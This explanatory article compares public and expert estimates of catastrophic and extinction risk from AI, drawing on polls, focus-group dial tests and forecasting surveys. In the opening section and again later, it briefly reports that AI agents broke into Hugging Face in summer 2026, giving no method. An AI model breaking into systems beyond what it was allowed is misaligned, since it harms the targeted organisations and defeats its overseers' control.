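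Hearing about a real incident may make people take the danger more seriously. Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests, in which focus groups listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they react to each part. Conservative and liberal men and women took part in separate groups. In the first round, in late July 2026, participants treated talk of catastrophe as conjecture. For the second, in August, Engagious added an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and reported that this addition had a "sizable persuasive effect".

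Most of the participants had still not heard of the break-in weeks afterwards, when Engagious told them about it. They found it persuasive once they knew, so the result supports both sides of the argument. Focus groups are too small to show how many Americans would react the same way.

The midterm elections in November 2026 partly tested this view, because they followed the break-ins and a month of prominent warnings. AI did not lead in any of the main polls on voters' priorities. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026), the economy came first, and clear majorities in both parties also called the future of democracy very important. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran came top in Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), reported at the end of October. On election day, about four in ten voters named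 the economy as the country's most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues*, 2026). EconoTimes reported an AP-NORC survey that did include AI, which ranked well behind the economy and living costs.

So a summer of alarming news did not make AI a leading issue, though it may have raised AI's priority from a very low level. The incidents also hadn't affected most voters' own lives the way prices or a war do, so they were a much milder test than the crisis Yank-Jacobs had in mind.

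Loss of control does come to mind for people already thinking about AI. GZERO Media (2026) reported that many respondents to an international Public First poll called AI that "takes control" a major source of anxiety. By contrast, YouGov found in Britain in 2023 that only 17% thought first of AI's apocalyptic potential, while 52% thought of everyday effects, such as on jobs and society. The two polls differ in place and method, so they don't establish a trend.

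### Support for rules without fear of catastrophe

Advocates of regulation may not need the public to fear extinction. In its first round of tests, Engagious found that participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch" for emergencies and tighter export controls on AI chips. Engagious' summary names no client or funder, but it describes a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails" and calls the rival script the "opposition", so whoever paid for the research probably wanted such rules.

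A much larger 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities supports the same point. It estimated that 70% of Americans wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and that 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. So at least 42% must have wanted regulation without worrying much. People who expected extinction were somewhat more likely to favor regulation, but the link was not robust.

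Support for a pause in AI research, by contrast, was clearly higher among people who expected extinction within fifty years, and among those who worried more or expected AI to do more harm than good. This makes sense, since a person can want AI companies to meet safety standards for the same reasons they want standards for cars or medicines, but would need a stronger reason to want the research stopped.

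## How public estimates compare with those of experts

In 2023, 61% of Americans agreed that AI could put humanity's future at risk, and the median AI researcher in another survey put the chance of doom at 5%. The first figure is a share of people and the second is a probability, so they don't show that the public was more worried than researchers. A researcher who answered 5% could easily also have agreed with the poll's statement.

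Suppose ten people put the chance that AI will end humanity at 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 60 and 60%. The median, the point with half the answers on either side, is 1.5%. The mean, the total divided by ten, is 13.9%. A pollster who asked these people whether AI could end humanity would report that 70% said yes, and one who asked whether AI was more likely than not to do so would report 20%. Most of the mean comes from the two people who answered 60%. If both had answered 20%, the mean would fall to 5.9% and the median would not change.

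### The public's numbers

Few pollsters have asked the public to estimate the risk as a percentage. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities offered its 2,444 respondents only verbal answers such as "moderately likely", so that poll has no median or mean probability. In June, it asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated a median of 15% and a mean of 26%. The most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people put the chance at exactly zero. A minority gave very high answers, which pulled the mean well above the median.

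The 15% probably overstates what a typical American believed. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) pointed to another survey, which framed the question differently and found a median of 1%, and argued that the true figure must be much lower than 15% because people see several other risks as bigger. A rough calculation supports this argument. In the April poll, AI ranked below all four of the other specific causes of extinction. Someone who gave AI a 15% chance, and each of the other four at least as much, would have to put the chance of extinction from at least one of the five at about 56% or more, if the causes are independent (1 − 0.85⁵). A typical American is probably not that pessimistic about the century. But people's estimates don't have to be consistent, and most people have presumably never added theirs up. Many may have had no settled figure in mind.

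The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median chance of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller.

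Both versions of the question influence the answers. People usually see percentages between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1% because it looks like the smallest available answer. The odds version showed people examples of very rare events just before they answered, including the 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn becomes US president, which suggests that the answer should be tiny. Few people have practice distinguishing a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance, so respondents seem to take their sense of scale from the question.

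PauseAI's *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks* lists a British poll by Public First in which people put the probability of extinction from AI at 9%, and about half were very or somewhat worried about it. The list doesn't give a time limit for the 9% or identify it as a median or a mean. The two were eleven points apart in Rethink Priorities' June poll.

### The experts' numbers

The most quoted expert figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The means for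 different versions of the question ranged from 14% to 19.4%, according to PauseAI.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described the resulting headlines as variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. This omits the other outcome in the survey question, disempowerment, which could leave billions of people alive but no longer in charge of their future. The researchers' median for extinction alone may well have been below 5%.

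Other estimates come from forecasting exercises. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments). They debated for months, with incentives to persuade one another, but did not converge. Leaving out the most extreme tenth of participants and a few who answered zero, estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

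The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers that panelists gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026. They estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. They gave one estimate for slow progress, where AI remains a capable assistant, and another for rapid progress, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

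| Who gave the estimate | Outcome caused by AI | Time limit | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, June 2023 | Extinction | 2100 | 15% | 26% |
| College graduates, answering in percentages | Extinction | 2100 | 2% | – |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| AI specialists in the 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | – |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% |
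| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | Death of over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% | – |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | Death of over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% | – |

The US adults gave the highest median estimate, even though they were estimating extinction alone. The last three rows cover outcomes that are easier to reach than extinction, so their figures should be higher than the rest.

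Definitions can affect expert estimates as much as they affect polls. The 2026 panel's median estimate was 0.08% by 2030 under slow progress and 1% under rapid progress. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, respondents gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by the same year. A chart in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner 2026) puts the highest, dangerous AI capabilities, at 21.5%. The experts in the second study were not necessarily more alarmed, because their definition of catastrophe was broad. It included either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a severe cyberattack that killed nobody might qualify.

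Expert estimates also depend on which experts are asked. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who already disagreed on the subject. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. AI safety researchers in a survey listed by PauseAI gave a median estimate of 30% for an existential catastrophe from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

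Selection can bias expert estimates in either direction. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone may avoid building it, which would leave AI researchers unusually unconcerned as a group. Those who do build it also have reasons to play down the danger. But worried people are drawn to safety research, and may be more likely to answer surveys about catastrophe.

When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and superforecasters and domain experts had been about equally accurate on them. The institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on these short-run questions and their views on long-run risks, so a good forecasting record does not show whose long-run estimates to believe. Superforecasters did badly on AI in particular. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International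 Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while domain experts gave 8.6%. That is some reason to discount the superforecasters' very low figure for extinction, though a person can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be right that it won't kill everyone. The educated members of the public who answered the same questions as the two groups were far less accurate than either, at about the level of the bottom 3% of participants.

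Estimates by prominent individuals attract more attention than any of these surveys. In September 2026, the head of alignment science at Anthropic wrote that AI could kill all humans and personally estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that such a number sounds scientific but has no data behind it. The article also misstated the time frame, changing "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

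Scribner collected several more estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, Elon Musk has put it at around 20%, and Dario Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave 10% to 20%, and said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". These people don't all mean the same thing by doom, and the estimates come disproportionately from people known for their views on the subject, so averaging them would not produce an expert consensus.

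### Measures on which the public is more worried

The best direct evidence that the public is more worried than experts comes from a survey that put the same questions to both groups. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters about the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, from threats to privacy to the collapse of civilization. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than experts did, and they rated existential risks in particular as more likely. The study reports the gap in statistical coefficients, which show its direction but not its size in percentage points.

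To survey experts, Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 people who had published at one of the three top machine learning conferences in the previous three years, offering a $50 gift card for ten minutes' work. Only 1.5% took part, so it is impossible to tell whether the rest were calmer or more anxious. The study also left open whether experts or voters were closer to the truth. Experts may be complacent about a technology they help to build, or voters may be reacting to emotive subjects such as terrorism.

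The two large numerical surveys of 2023 are consistent with this result. The public's median estimate was three times the researchers' (15% against 5%) and its mean was also higher (26% against 16.2%), even though the researchers' question covered more outcomes and had no deadline. The comparison of ratings deserves more weight than these figures because the public's percentages depend so much on the format.

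Americans are also more pessimistic than experts about AI in general. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern when 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts judged short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or regarding humans as a threat. The experts thought the scenarios were more likely to happen, but saw less risk and more benefit in them. Most of the 71 scenarios had nothing to do with extinction, so the results are evidence about attitudes to AI as a whole.

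A survey at Harvard University in March 2026 found a far larger gap, with a median estimate ten times the researchers', but its respondents were not a sample of the general public. Kestin and Soares questioned people who had come to hear Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, speak about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after the talk. Their median answer for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range before the talk and the 60–80% range afterward. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

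People who attend a talk about a book with that title are not typical of the public. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. When they estimated the chance, they were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which the researchers surveyed in 2023 were not. They chose from seven ranges, five of them above 20%, whereas the researchers typed in a number. Anyone who thought the chance was one in a million had to pick "under 5%", which was counted as 2.5% when calculating the mean.

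The survey is more useful as a test of how firmly people hold their estimates. Of the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine gave a higher range after an hour of talk and discussion, and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their range and none raised it. Some newcomers may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Still, one event shifted the newcomers' estimates by an average of 12 points, which suggests that they did not hold them firmly.

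### A measure on which the public is less worried

The public thought a smaller disaster was less likely than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The public put it at 35%, the median expert at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

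The gap is unlikely to be a product of the question's format, because the question had a definite threshold and deadline, and the answers fell in the middle of the scale, where people judge probabilities much better than they do near zero. The public sample, weighted to resemble the country, consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier research. The survey ended before the AI break-ins of summer 2026, which may have raised the public's figure since.

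One likely reason the public is gloomier about AI than experts are, yet less inclined to predict a major accident, is that it expects AI to be less capable. In the institute's spring survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. The public's median was 2037. People who think AI will stay fairly weak have less reason to expect it to bring down a power grid, but they can still dislike its effects on jobs or friendships.

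Doubt that AI will become powerful makes the 2023 extinction estimates harder to explain, however. Extinction would require far more powerful AI than an accident that killed 50 people, so someone with that doubt should give extinction a very low probability. The 2023 poll's median of 15% for extinction by 2100 is hard to reconcile with the 2026 panel's median of 35% for 50 deaths by 2050, although nobody took part in both surveys as far as the published results show.

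### How far the two agree

The college graduates and the tournament's AI specialists gave similar median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100, at 2% and 3%, while the superforecasters' median was 0.38%. The similarity is weak evidence that the graduates and specialists share a belief, because the graduates' median fell to 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds. Specialists would probably have moved less, since most had thought about the question beforehand, but even a small fraction of that shift would be far larger than the difference between 2% and 3%.

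Rethink Priorities suggested in 2023 that the public's estimates were "not obviously very out of step" with those of researchers concerned about AI risk. The individual estimates it used for comparison ranged from 2% to over 90%, so almost any figure would have fallen within that range.

The public and experts agree more about how the dangers compare with one another. In the 2024 study, voters and experts rated existential risks as much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging if they happened. More than half of each group wanted international bodies, treaties or nongovernmental organizations to manage the risks, and few trusted technology companies to do it.

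Voters were more in favor of slowing AI development than experts were. Some of that gap may reflect the experts' gender, since 99 of them were men. In 2023, Rethink Priorities had found that opposition to a pause was about one and a half times as common among men as among women. The gap between voters and experts may also have narrowed since the two groups were surveyed. By November 2026, over half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Two months earlier, 77% of Americans had chosen one of those two options in Quinnipiac's poll.
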